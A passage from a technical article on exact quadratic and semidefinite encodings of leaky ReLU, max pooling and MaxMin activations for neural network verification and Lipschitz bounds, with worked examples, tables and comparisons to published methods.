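The paper prints Q₂₂ = −2T, an omission that also affects the ReLU. At a true pair, the constraint for a single unit has an excess of 2λy², which again makes it loose for λ > 0 and false for λ < 0. Without links, T is zero. If the property is also linear, the diagonal entry for each unit in the last hidden layer is zero, so every other entry in that row must be zero too. This forces λᵢ = 0 unless all the weights into the unit are zero, and the program would lose its quadratic constraints in that layer.

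For a unit of known sign, it is simpler to substitute y = x or y = αx and remove y from the program. Increasing λ in the term −2λ(y − x)² can only help, and substitution has the effect of an infinitely large λ. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) does the same in a method based on polyhedra, where such a unit needs no new variable. The program should still include the bounds on x. For an active leaky ReLU, y ≥ αx is equivalent to x ≥ 0, but Lemma 4 replaces α with β in that inequality and so discards this information.

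### The same constraints through the ReLU

A leaky ReLU can also borrow its constraints from the ReLU. Let r = max(0, x). Then y = αx + (1 − α)r, since the right-hand side is x for x ≥ 0 and αx for x < 0. Solving for r gives

r = (y − αx)/(1 − α) and r − x = (y − x)/(1 − α).

Substituting these into the three ReLU conditions turns r ≥ 0 into y ≥ αx and r ≥ x into y ≥ x, since 1 − α is positive. The equation r(r − x) = 0 becomes (y − αx)(y − x) = 0 after multiplication by (1 − α)². A ReLU proof with multipliers λ, ν and η becomes a leaky ReLU proof with multipliers λ/(1 − α)², ν/(1 − α) and η/(1 − α), and the conversion is reversible. The constraints that link units also carry over, because the differences between two units obey the same formulas. Both routes therefore give equally tight bounds.

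Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove a general form of this correspondence. They write the substitution as an invertible matrix R and show that a function with slopes α and β satisfies the constraint with matrix RᵀMR exactly when the ReLU satisfies the one with matrix M. Every valid constraint for the ReLU, including those in their complete set, therefore has a counterpart for the leaky ReLU. A program written for ReLU networks can use the rewriting directly if it allows a linear path around each activation layer to carry the term αx.

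### Slopes above 1

When the slope a on the negative side exceeds 1, ax lies below x for negative x and above it for positive x. The function is then min(ax, x). The equation (y − ax)(y − x) = 0 still holds, but both linear inequalities reverse:

y ≤ x and y ≤ ax.

The rewriting through the ReLU produces this reversal automatically, because dividing by 1 − a, which is now negative, turns the inequalities round.

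Fazlyab and colleagues include slopes above 1 in their sector result, but Lemma 3 covers only a maximum. Setting α = 1 and β = a in that lemma gives the constraints for max(x, ax), which is not leaky ReLU when a > 1. With a = 2 and x = 1, for example, leaky ReLU returns 1, but the constraint y ≥ 2x requires at least 2. The correct matrix for a > 1 keeps the entries that contain λ and changes the sign of those that contain ν and η.

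### Why a purely quadratic form cannot tell max from min

Without the constant 1 in the vector, a constraint has the form [x; y]ᵀM[x; y] ≥ 0. Changing the sign of both x and y leaves the left-hand side unchanged. So if the leaky ReLU satisfies the constraint, the function whose graph is rotated 180 degrees about the origin does too. That function is −max(−αx, −x) = min(αx, x), which has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope α for positive ones.

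Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove this for the ReLU and its flipped version, and their argument does not depend on the slopes. For a single unit, the identity and y = αx also satisfy every valid constraint, because a quadratic form that is nonnegative on both half-lines of the graph is nonnegative on both full lines. Constraints that multiply terms from two units, such as (yᵢ − αxᵢ)(yⱼ − αxⱼ) ≥ 0, exclude the identity, but no quadratic constraint excludes the flipped function, however many units it links.

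The linear inequalities can distinguish leaky ReLU from the flipped function, because y − x changes sign when x and y both change sign. At x = 1 the flipped function returns α, which violates y ≥ x.

The linear inequalities help only if the rest of the problem also contains linear or constant terms. Suppose every other term is purely quadratic, as in a Lipschitz analysis or a stability test around the origin without biases. Let q(v) be the quadratic part of the weighted sum and p(v) the linear part contributed by y ≥ x and y ≥ αx. If q(v) + p(v) ≤ 0 for every v, then replacing v with −v gives q(v) − p(v) ≤ 0. Averaging the two gives q(v) ≤ 0, so the proof works without the linear inequalities.

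### One interval, and then two units

Let α = 0.1 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 2. The convex hull of the graph is the triangle with corners (−1, −0.1), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Its lower sides are the two linear inequalities, and its upper side is the chord between the end points. Antal and colleagues give the general formula for that chord,

y ≤ ((u − αl)x − (1 − α)ul)/(u − l),

which here becomes y ≤ 0.7x + 0.6. No convex relaxation of a single unit can be tighter than this triangle.

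The sector and the triangle overlap, but neither contains the other. The point (−1, −1) lies only in the sector, and (0, 0.5) lies only in the triangle. Only points on the graph satisfy the exact conditions. Neither the graph nor the sector is convex, so a semidefinite program cannot use either quadratic description directly. Raghunathan and colleagues treat x², xy and y² as separate unknowns X, Y and Z, and require only that the matrix with rows (1, x, y), (x, X, Y) and (y, Y, Z) be positive semidefinite. This program is dual to the search for multipliers, and under mild conditions the two give the same bounds.

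The effect of the relaxation is easy to calculate here. The input bounds give x² ≤ x + 2, and the quadratic condition gives (y − 0.55x)² ≤ (0.45x)². What remains of these conditions after relaxation is

|y − 0.55x| ≤ 0.45√(x + 2).

For example, at x = 0 the program allows y ≈ 0.64 with X = 2, Y = 1.1 and Z = 1.01, although the true output is 0. The exact encoding also includes linear inequalities, which the relaxation leaves unchanged.

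| Permitted values of y | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Area of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (exact conditions) | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sector | −1 to −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 to 2 | 2.25 |
| Convex hull | −0.1 | 0 to 0.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Sector, relaxed | −1 to −0.1 | −0.64 to 0.64 | −0.23 to 1.33 | 0.2 to 2 | 4.2 |
| Exact conditions, relaxed | −0.1 | 0 to 0.64 | 1 to 1.33 | 2 | 0.975 |

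For one unit, the relaxed exact encoding is much tighter than the relaxed sector but slightly looser than the triangle. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that their program is looser than the triangle for a single ReLU. Adding the chord as a linear constraint makes the relaxed exact encoding as tight as the triangle.

With several units the order can change. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs whose inputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the units are instead leaky ReLUs with α = 0.1, and x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], the sum s of the two outputs ranges from −0.2 to 2. The triangles treat the units separately and give a range of −0.2 to 2.9.

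The quadratic constraints do better at the upper end because the squares of the two inputs add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 4. For any number t and any c > 0, t ≤ c/2 + t²/(2c). Applying this to each output minus 0.55 times its input, and adding the results, gives

s ≤ 1.1x₁ + c + 0.405/c.

The best choice, c = √0.405, yields s ≤ 2.37.

This proof uses only the sector constraint, so the exact encoding does not improve the upper bound. It does improve the lower bound considerably, because the linear inequalities give s ≥ 0.2x₁ ≥ −0.2, the true minimum, whereas the sector constraint gives only −2.37. The equality would not help without the linear inequalities. The input box is symmetric, so a purely quadratic description also has to cover the flipped function, for which s can be as low as −2.

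*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) suggests how far this tightness extends in ReLU networks. It studies the problem of finding the smallest input change that brings the hidden layer's output close to a given target. The relaxation is generally exact for one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, but usually loose for several.

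The equality may also cause numerical trouble in deep networks. Interior-point solvers work reliably when some feasible matrix has only positive eigenvalues. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* tested which constraints destroy this property in ReLU networks, and found that the equality and the upper bounds on hidden outputs had the most influence. In ten-layer networks, the original program of Raghunathan and colleagues solved 14 per cent of the test problems, and a variant that weakened the equality to y(y − x) ≤ 0 and replaced y ≥ 0 with the leaky inequality y ≥ 0.01x solved 4 per cent. Allowing the equality an error of 0.01 in the original program raised the share to 100 per cent, but made the relaxation noticeably looser. Keeping the equality and dropping the bounds on hidden outputs also solved every problem, with little loss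 of tightness, so it makes sense to try removing those bounds before giving up the exact encoding.

One reason the matrix can fail to have only positive eigenvalues is specific to the ReLU. A ReLU that is always inactive always outputs zero, and an upper bound of zero on that output forces a zero onto the matrix's diagonal. An inactive leaky ReLU outputs αx, so its output still varies and its diagonal entry can stay positive.

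## Max pooling described exactly

A leaky ReLU is the maximum of αx and x, two multiples of the same number. Max pooling takes the maximum of separate numbers. For a window with two entries, x₁ and x₂, the exact description has the same form:

y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, (y − x₁)(y − x₂) = 0.

The equation makes y equal to one of the entries, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one. Conversely, the maximum satisfies all three conditions.

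This is the ReLU encoding in different variables. Since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), let p = x₁ − x₂ be the input of a ReLU and r = y − x₂ its output. Then r ≥ 0 becomes y ≥ x₂, r ≥ p becomes y ≥ x₁, and r(r − p) = 0 becomes the equation above. A program that handles ReLUs can therefore handle this window too, as long as x₂ can bypass the ReLU. Some solvers have no such bypass. For one of them, Reluplex, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) sends x₂ through a ReLU of its own:

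max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on x₂. The second ReLU is always active, so a semidefinite program can leave it out and use x₂ directly.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, start instead from the formula max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|. To turn this into constraints, write a = 2y − x₁ − x₂ for the absolute value and require a ≥ 0 and a² = (x₁ − x₂)². The quadratic equation is the same as before, because

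a² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4(y − x₁)(y − x₂).

The inequality a ≥ 0 only requires y to be at least the average of the entries. The description is still exact, because the smaller of two different entries lies below their average, but fewer properties can be proved from it with multipliers. Without bounds on the inputs, even y ≥ x₁ cannot be proved this way. The product (y − x₁)(y − x₂) takes both signs, so its multiplier would have to be zero, and the inequality for the average alone does not imply y ≥ x₁. It is better to keep both linear inequalities, y ≥ x₁ and y ≥ x₂.

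### What the encoding can prove about one window

Let the entries be t and −t, with −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. The output is y = max(t, −t) = |t|, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1. The box gives 1 − t² ≥ 0, in the form that Fazlyab and colleagues use for input sets, and the pooling equation is (y − t)(y + t) = y² − t² = 0. The identity

2 − 2y = (1 − y)² + (1 − t²) + (t² − y²)

completes the proof. On the right, the first term is a square, the second is nonnegative because of the box, and the third is zero. In the language of multipliers, the input constraint and the pooling equation both have weight 1. The lower bound y ≥ 0 follows from adding y ≥ t and y ≥ −t.

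The result is worse if the two entries vary independently over [−1, 1]. The maximum is still at most 1, but the constraints xᵢ² ≤ 1 and the exact encoding prove only y ≤ √2 ≈ 1.41. To see why, take the points

(x₁, x₂, y) = (√2, 0, √2) and (0, √2, √2).

At both points, y is the true maximum, so every valid pooling constraint holds. Each point lies outside the box, but x₁² and x₂² each average exactly 1 over the two points. The input terms in the weighted sum therefore average to zero, whatever their multipliers. The pooling terms are nonnegative, so the safety term y − d must be nonpositive, which requires d ≥ √2.

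The same argument applies to k independent entries, using the k points in which one entry is √k and the others are 0. The best provable bound is then √k, which is 2 for a 2×2 window and 3 for a 3×3 window. A constraint that uses the input bounds can improve this bound, but a better description of the maximum cannot, because the points satisfy any description that is valid for all inputs. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1, since the upper bound of a maximum is the largest of the upper bounds. A verifier should therefore add interval bounds for every pooled output.

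The solver Planet uses another linear constraint, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* also describes. If lᵢ is a lower bound on xᵢ, then

y ≤ Σᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) + maxᵢ lᵢ.

The bound holds because the sum contains the largest entry minus its lower bound, and the other terms are nonnegative. For two entries in [−1, 1], the bound becomes y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1. Together with y ≤ 1, y ≥ x₁ and y ≥ x₂, it describes the convex hull of the graph over the box.

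The quadratic constraints can still improve on that convex hull when several windows depend on related inputs. Let y₁ = max(t, −t) and y₂ = max(s, −s), where t² + s² ≤ 1. The equations give y₁² + y₂² = t² + s² ≤ 1, so y₁ + y₂ is at most √2, its true maximum. The convex hulls of the two windows, taken separately, also allow y₁ = y₂ = 1 at t = s = 0, so they give only the bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

### Windows with more than two entries

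For k entries, the natural equation is

(y − x₁)(y − x₂) ⋯ (y − xₖ) = 0.

Together with y ≥ xᵢ for every i, the product constraint still describes the maximum exactly, but it has degree k. With three entries it is already cubic, and DeepSDP accepts only quadratic constraints. The two standard ways to lower the degree both add variables.

One is to build the maximum from pairs. For a 2×2 window,

v = max(x₁, x₂), w = max(x₃, x₄), y = max(v, w),

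where v and w are new variables, and each of the three maxima has its own two inequalities and one equation. To prove that this is exact, work upwards from the entries. The constraints on v force it to be the larger of x₁ and x₂, and those on w force it to be the larger of x₃ and x₄. The last three constraints then make y the larger of v and w, which is the largest of all four entries. Any larger window works the same way. A tree for k entries has k − 1 pairwise maxima, and all but the last need a new variable for their output.

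The other way is to add a selector zᵢ for each entry and require

y ≥ xᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0, z₁ + … + zₖ = 1, zᵢ(y − xᵢ) = 0.

Since the selectors add up to 1, at least one of them is positive. If zᵢ is positive, the last equation gives y = xᵢ, and the inequalities ensure that this is the largest entry. Conversely, for any input, the constraints are satisfied when y is the maximum, the selector of one largest entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Without the inequalities y ≥ xᵢ, y could be any entry of the window.

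Although this description is exact, the S-procedure cannot use it to bound y from above. No constraint contains zᵢ², so the diagonal entry for zᵢ in the final matrix is zero. The rest of that row must then be zero too, which forces the multiplier of zᵢ(y − xᵢ) to be zero and leaves only the inequalities y ≥ xᵢ.

Adding zᵢ² = zᵢ solves this problem. The equation is legitimate because selectors with values 0 and 1 exist for every input, and it makes zᵢ ≥ 0 redundant. It also helps to eliminate the last selector by substituting zₖ = 1 − z₁ − … − zₖ₋₁, since the S-procedure never multiplies the equation for the sum by another variable. In the example max(t, −t), the two selector equations then add up to y = σt, where σ = 2z₁ − 1 and σ² = 1. The proof of y ≤ 1 is now

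2 − 2σt = (σ − t)² + (1 − σ²) + (1 − t²).

*Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) gives two exact encodings of the ReLU, one of which uses a 0/1 switch much like a selector. It notes that equivalent quadratic encodings can have different relaxations, and leaves open which encoding is better. The selectors with and without zᵢ² = zᵢ are an extreme example.

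The table below counts what each encoding adds for one window, using the improved version of the selectors. The extra variables do not include the output y.

| | Tree, 2×2 | Selectors, 2×2 | Tree, 3×3 | Selectors, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variables | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Linear inequalities | 6 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Quadratic equations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 18 |

In their original form, the selectors need 4 or 9 extra variables, one linear equation, 8 or 18 linear inequalities, and 4 or 9 quadratic equations. The tree has fewer extra variables than either version of the selectors, and the number of extra variables determines the size of the matrix in the semidefinite program.

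Overlapping windows can share parts of their trees. Pintore and Després build pooling layers by taking pairwise maxima along the rows and then along the columns. In their example, a 2×2 window moves one step at a time over a 3×3 input and produces four outputs. This takes six pairwise maxima along the rows and four along the columns, ten in total, whereas four separate trees would need twelve. But for a single 3×3 window, their construction computes 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 pairwise maxima, because neighbouring pairs overlap, while a simple tree needs only eight.

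### Differences between two runs

For two entries, the constraint on the changes Δx₁, Δx₂ and Δy between two runs follows from the slope restriction of the ReLU, Δr(Δr − Δp) ≤ 0. Substituting r = y − x₂ and p = x₁ − x₂ gives

(Δy − Δx₁)(Δy − Δx₂) ≤ 0,

so the change in the maximum lies between the changes in the two entries. As with a single leaky ReLU, every value in between can occur, so for one window the constraint describes the possible differences exactly.

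It is tempting to impose the same constraint on every pair in a larger window, but this is wrong. Let the entries be (0, 0, 0) in the first run and (0, 0, 1) in the second. Then Δx = (0, 0, 1) and Δy = 1, and for the first two entries

(Δy − Δx₁)(Δy − Δx₂) = (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1,

which is positive. The output has followed the third entry, and the constraint for the first pair takes no account of that entry. The other two pairs satisfy the constraint in this example, but moving the 1 to another position makes one of them fail instead. A Lipschitz program that used these pairwise constraints could certify a bound below the true constant, much as the original version of LipSDP could.

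The tree avoids this error because each of its maxima really has only two inputs. With v = max(x₁, x₂) and y = max(v, x₃), the valid constraints are

(Δv − Δx₁)(Δv − Δx₂) ≤ 0 and (Δy − Δv)(Δy − Δx₃) ≤ 0.

In the example, Δv = 0 and Δy = 1, so both products are zero. The selectors have no comparable incremental form, because the change in zᵢ(y − xᵢ) between the two runs depends on the values as well as their differences. The program would therefore have to contain both runs in full.

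### MaxMin and Householder activations

MaxMin is an activation function that takes a pair of numbers and returns both the larger and the smaller. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants use it because it preserves the length of gradients. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) derives incremental constraints for MaxMin and two generalizations, GroupSort and the Householder activation. GroupSort sorts the numbers within each group. The Householder activation uses a fixed vector h of length 1. It leaves a vector v unchanged if hᵀv is positive and otherwise reflects it to v − 2h(hᵀv). With h = (1, −1)/√2, the Householder activation is MaxMin.

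The constraints for GroupSort use the facts that sorting never increases the distance between two inputs and that it preserves the sum of each group. The first fact is an inequality, so its multiplier must be nonnegative. The second is an equation that leads to three quadratic equations, whose multipliers can have either sign. For the Householder activation, the second fact is instead that the component of the input perpendicular to h does not change.

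For MaxMin, these facts amount to the two-input constraint derived above. Let a and b be the changes in the two inputs and m the change in the maximum. Since the sum is preserved, the minimum changes by a + b − m. Then

a² + b² − m² − (a + b − m)² = −2(m − a)(m − b).

The left-hand side is nonnegative exactly when m lies between a and b.

The same paper shows how a careless rewriting can lose this information. Using two ReLUs, MaxMin is

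max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁).

For this version, LipSDP bounds the squared length of the output difference by 2 times that of the input difference, although the correct factor is 1. If the inputs change by (1, 0), the outputs change by (s₁, s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Both ReLUs encode the same switch, so their slopes, which lie in [0, 1], always add up to 1. LipSDP treats the ReLUs as independent, so its bound must also cover s₁ = s₂ = 1, where the outputs change by (1, 1) and the factor is 2. Writing the minimum as x₁ + x₂ − max(x₁, x₂) avoids the second ReLU, and the identity above then gives the correct factor.

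### All quadratic constraints on a maximum

In addition to constraints on differences, there is the question of which quadratic constraints hold for the values. Vahedi Noori and colleagues answer it completely for the Householder activation, and hence for MaxMin. Let M be the matrix of a quadratic form in the input v and the output w, without constant or linear terms. The activation satisfies the constraint with matrix M if and only if

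[I; I]ᵀ M [I; I] ⪰ 0 and [I; I − 2hhᵀ]ᵀ M [I; I − 2hhᵀ] ⪰ 0.

Each condition covers one linear piece of the activation. On the piece where hᵀv ≥ 0, the output is v, so the quadratic form becomes vᵀKv, where K is the first matrix. This form must be nonnegative on that half-space. Since vᵀKv is the same for v and −v, it must then be nonnegative everywhere, so K ⪰ 0. The same argument applies to the second piece.

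These two conditions are ordinary linear matrix inequalities. But for a layer of n ReLUs, the complete set in the same paper involves 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, which require vᵀKv ≥ 0 only for vectors v with nonnegative entries. Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete.

The argument carries over to the maximum alone. For y = max(x₁, x₂), let M be a 3×3 matrix acting on (x₁, x₂, y). The two linear pieces are y = x₁ and y = x₂, each on a half-plane, so the conditions are

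A₁ᵀMA₁ ⪰ 0 and A₂ᵀMA₂ ⪰ 0,

where A₁ sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, x₁) and A₂ sends it to (x₁, x₂, x₂). Both are conditions on 2×2 matrices, and again there is no copositivity.

We can list all the solutions using the variables y, u₁ = y − x₁ and u₂ = y − x₂. The first condition concerns only vectors with u₁ = 0, and the second only vectors with u₂ = 0. Neither involves the matrix entry that multiplies u₁u₂, so we can change this entry freely. If c is the coefficient of y², and b₁ and b₂ are the entries linking y to u₁ and u₂, setting the free entry to b₁b₂/c makes the whole matrix positive semidefinite. (If c = 0, then b₁ and b₂ must also be zero, and we set the entry to 0.) Changing the entry adds a multiple of (y − x₁)(y − x₂) to the quadratic form. Every purely quadratic constraint on the maximum of two numbers is therefore a multiple of the pooling equation plus a form that is nonnegative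 for all vectors and so carries no information.

Therefore, no better purely quadratic constraints exist for a single window of two entries. As with the leaky ReLU, only the linear inequalities can distinguish the maximum from the minimum.

With three entries, copositivity returns. When x₁ is the largest, u₁ = 0 and both u₂ and u₃ are nonnegative, so this piece is smaller than a half-space and the sign argument no longer applies. The additional freedom is useful, because it allows constraints such as

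u₁² + u₂² + u₃² − 2u₁u₂ − 2u₁u₃ − 2u₂u₃ ≥ 0.

At a true maximum, at least one uᵢ is zero, so the left-hand side reduces to the square of the difference of the other two. But at u = (1, 1, 1), where y exceeds all three entries by 1, the left-hand side equals −3. Replacing each uᵢ with cᵢuᵢ, for positive numbers cᵢ, gives further valid constraints. Any point with u₁, u₂ and u₃ all positive violates the constraint with cᵢ = 1/uᵢ. These infinitely many quadratic constraints, together with y ≥ xᵢ, therefore describe the maximum of three numbers exactly without extra variables, even though the natural equation is cubic.

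A semidefinite program that searches over such constraints needs a substitute for copositivity. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use the standard one, which requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. This is equivalent to copositivity when there are at most four nonnegative variables. Each piece of a 2×2 window has three nonnegative differences, and y does not count towards the limit because it can have either sign. Four semidefinite conditions and some additional nonnegative unknowns are therefore enough to describe the complete set for this window. A 3×3 window has eight nonnegative differences on each piece, so the substitute may exclude some valid constraints.

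### Which verifiers use exact encodings

Published semidefinite verifiers appear to make little or no use of these encodings. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this class of methods as mainly transforming the ReLU. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) gives the constraints for ReLU networks and refers to earlier work for other common activations. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* also formulates its program for ReLUs. Wang and colleagues come closest to a general method. They note that ReLU networks can represent any piecewise-linear function, so the ReLU encoding can be used to construct encodings for other functions, and they do this for a clipped ReLU but not for pooling. Their experiments use fully connected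 ReLU networks. There is thus no direct evidence of how tight the tree or the selectors would be in a trained convolutional network.

Exact encodings of pooling are well established in mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with variables restricted to whole numbers. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* uses selectors δᵢ that are 0 or 1 and add up to 1, along with y ≥ xᵢ and

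y ≤ xᵢ + (U − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ),

where U is an upper bound on all the entries and lᵢ a lower bound on xᵢ. If δᵢ = 1, this forces y = xᵢ. If δᵢ = 0, it holds automatically, because y ≤ U and xᵢ ≥ lᵢ. The solver first allows fractional selectors, which gives a linear program, and then splits the problem into cases until the answer is certain.

The linear program can be loose. For two independent entries in [−1, 1], it allows x₁ = x₂ = 1, δ₁ = δ₂ = ½ and y = 2, whereas the semidefinite relaxation gives √2. In a mixed-integer program, a loose relaxation only slows the solver, since splitting eventually removes the error. One of the paper's benchmarks is a collision-detection network with a pooling layer between hidden layers of 40 and 19 units. It has 500 properties to check, and most of the solvers settled all of them within about ten seconds. According to the paper, the main obstacle for larger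 networks is the growing amount of computation the linear programs require.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, tightens the linear program for the maximum of d affine functions of the same inputs. This covers the ReLU and max pooling after a convolution. The usual constraints depend only on the range of each function, not on which inputs produce which values. For example, let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs in [0, 1]. At x = (1, 0) the usual relaxation allows y = 0.25, but the inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ is valid and forces y = 0 there.

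Anderson and colleagues derive constraints that exactly describe the convex hull of the maximum when the inputs lie in a box. For the ReLU, the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the solver adds them only when the current solution violates them. Finding a violated constraint takes time proportional to the number of inputs for the ReLU, or to that number times d for a maximum of d functions. In tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, adding constraints this way for a few rounds sped up the commercial solver Gurobi by orders of magnitude.

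## Max pooling treated as a bound on gain

With pairwise trees, a layer that pools 16 channels of 28×28 entries with 2×2 windows needs 6,272 extra variables, two for each of its 3,136 windows. For a Lipschitz bound there is a much cheaper alternative, which is to ignore which entry wins and keep only the fact that the output changes by no more than the window does:

(Δy)² ≤ (Δu₁)² + … + (Δuₖ)².

This bound is a single quadratic constraint for a window of any size, and it adds no variables. A layer-by-layer Lipschitz program passes a quantity of the same form from one layer to the next, so pooling requires no separate matrix inequality.

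### The Lipschitz constant with and without overlap

Let u and v be the contents of one window in two runs, and suppose that max u ≥ max v. If uⱼ is the largest entry of u, then max v ≥ vⱼ, and therefore

0 ≤ max u − max v ≤ uⱼ − vⱼ.

The output changes by no more than one of the entries does, which proves the inequality above. If max v is larger, the same argument works with the two runs exchanged. If the windows of a layer do not overlap, each input entry appears in at most one of them, so summing the inequality over all windows gives ‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δu‖², and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. No smaller constant works, because raising the largest entry of a window by δ also raises the output by δ.

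With overlapping windows, an entry can appear in several of these sums. If n is the largest number of windows that share an entry, the same addition gives ‖Δy‖² ≤ n‖Δu‖². Raising an entry that is the largest in all n of its windows raises n outputs by the same amount, which gives equality. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly √n.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove this by writing the layer as a matrix with a single 1 in each row, marking the largest entry in that window. The columns are orthogonal, so the norm of the matrix is the square root of the largest number of 1s in any column. For k×k windows that move s entries at a time across an image, they find that n = ⌈k/s⌉².

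| Window | Stride | Windows sharing an entry, n | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3×3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Avant and Morgansen remark that researchers sometimes overlook the effect of overlap between pooling windows. The mistake is serious because it makes the certified bound too small. In a network with three pooling layers of 3×3 windows and stride 2, ignoring overlap would make the product of the layer constants too small by a factor of 8.

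Their own method multiplies together one bound for each layer and needs no semidefinite program, which made it practical for AlexNet and VGG-16, another large image classifier. They tighten the product by tracking entries that are certain to be zero for all inputs near a given image. A pooled output is certain to be zero if every entry in its window is.

### One weight per channel

A single constant for the whole layer treats all channels alike. Pauli and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, give each channel j its own weight λⱼ ≥ 0, which is legitimate because pooling acts on each channel separately. Let Δu[i] be the vector of changes in all channels at position i, and let Δy be the vector of changes in the pooled outputs of one window. With X = diag(λ₁, …, λ_c), adding the weighted inequalities of the c channels gives

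Σᵢ Δu[i]ᵀ X Δu[i] − Δyᵀ X Δy ≥ 0,

where i runs over the positions in the window. No position may have a smaller weight than the output, since the constraint would then fail whenever that position held the winner.

The 2022 paper covers windows whose size equals the stride. For the general case, Pauli and colleagues include the Lipschitz constant μ of the pooling layer in their 2024 paper. Summed over the whole signal, the weighted change at the input is then at least as large as the weighted change at the output if

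X₋ = μ²X, with X diagonal,

where X₋ and X are, as for activation layers, the matrices before and after the layer.

The separate weights can make the bound much tighter. Suppose a first layer multiplies channel 1 by 1 and channel 2 by 10, the network pools each channel over one window, and the last layer returns 10 times the first result plus the second. The spectral norms of the two linear layers are 10 and √101, so the product bound is about 100.5. This bound is loose because no channel has a large factor in both layers. With λ₁ = 200 and λ₂ = 2, the constraint certifies √200 ≈ 14.1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

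### Joining the convolutional layers

One could write a convolution as a large fully connected layer, but its weight matrix would repeat the same kernel at every position. Pauli and colleagues treat the convolution instead as a dynamical system that moves along the signal. For a one-dimensional kernel K[0], …, K[r], a memory x[i] stores the last r inputs:

x[i+1] = A x[i] + B u[i],

v[i] = C x[i] + D u[i] + b.

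The matrices A and B only shift the stored inputs. C = (K[r], …, K[1]) and D = K[0] contain the kernel, and v[i] is the signal that enters the activation function.

For a convolution, an activation with slopes in [0, 1] and a pooling layer, taken together, the condition is that some positive definite P and some nonnegative diagonal Λ satisfy

[ P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB, −CᵀΛ ; −BᵀPA, X₋ − BᵀPB, −DᵀΛ ; −ΛC, −ΛD, 2Λ − μ²X ] ⪰ 0.

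To see why this is enough, let z[i] be the output of the activation and multiply the matrix on both sides by the vector of changes (Δx[i], Δu[i], Δz[i]). The result is

Δx[i]ᵀPΔx[i] − Δx[i+1]ᵀPΔx[i+1] + Δu[i]ᵀX₋Δu[i] − μ²Δz[i]ᵀXΔz[i] ≥ 2Δz[i]ᵀΛ(Δv[i] − Δz[i]),

and the slope restriction makes the right-hand side nonnegative. Now add these inequalities over all positions. The terms with P cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last. The first is zero because the memory starts empty in both runs, and the last has a minus sign, so the inequality remains true without it. What remains is

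Σ Δu[i]ᵀX₋Δu[i] ≥ μ² Σ Δz[i]ᵀXΔz[i],

and by the pooling constraint the right-hand side is at least the weighted change in the pooled outputs. If the kernel has only one entry, there is no memory, and for μ = 1 the condition reduces to the one for an activation layer with weight matrix D.

The size of the matrix depends on the kernel and the number of channels, but not on the length of the signal. Images need two memories, one for each direction. The second convolution in LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, has a 5×5 kernel and maps 6 channels to 16, so its matrix has 110 rows for an image of any size.

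As in a network without pooling, each layer's matrix X becomes X₋ for the next layer, and the program minimizes the Lipschitz bound γ. Where the network flattens its signal into a vector for the fully connected layers, the program repeats X once per position. Max pooling affects the program only through the factor μ² and the requirement that X be diagonal. For fully connected networks, Pauli and colleagues prove that such a chain of small conditions gives the same bound as LipSDP's single large matrix, so working layer by layer does not by itself loosen the bound.

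### Why the weights must be diagonal

Off-diagonal entries in X are not valid for max pooling, although they would be useful because they describe how changes in different channels combine. For a counterexample, let X have the rows (1, c) and (c, 1), with 0 < c < 1, and take a window with two positions and two channels. All entries are 0 in the first run. In the second run, channel 1 has a 1 at the first position and channel 2 has a 1 at the second position.

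| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Change in channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Quadratic form with X | 1 | 1 | 2 + 2c | (1 + c)/2 |

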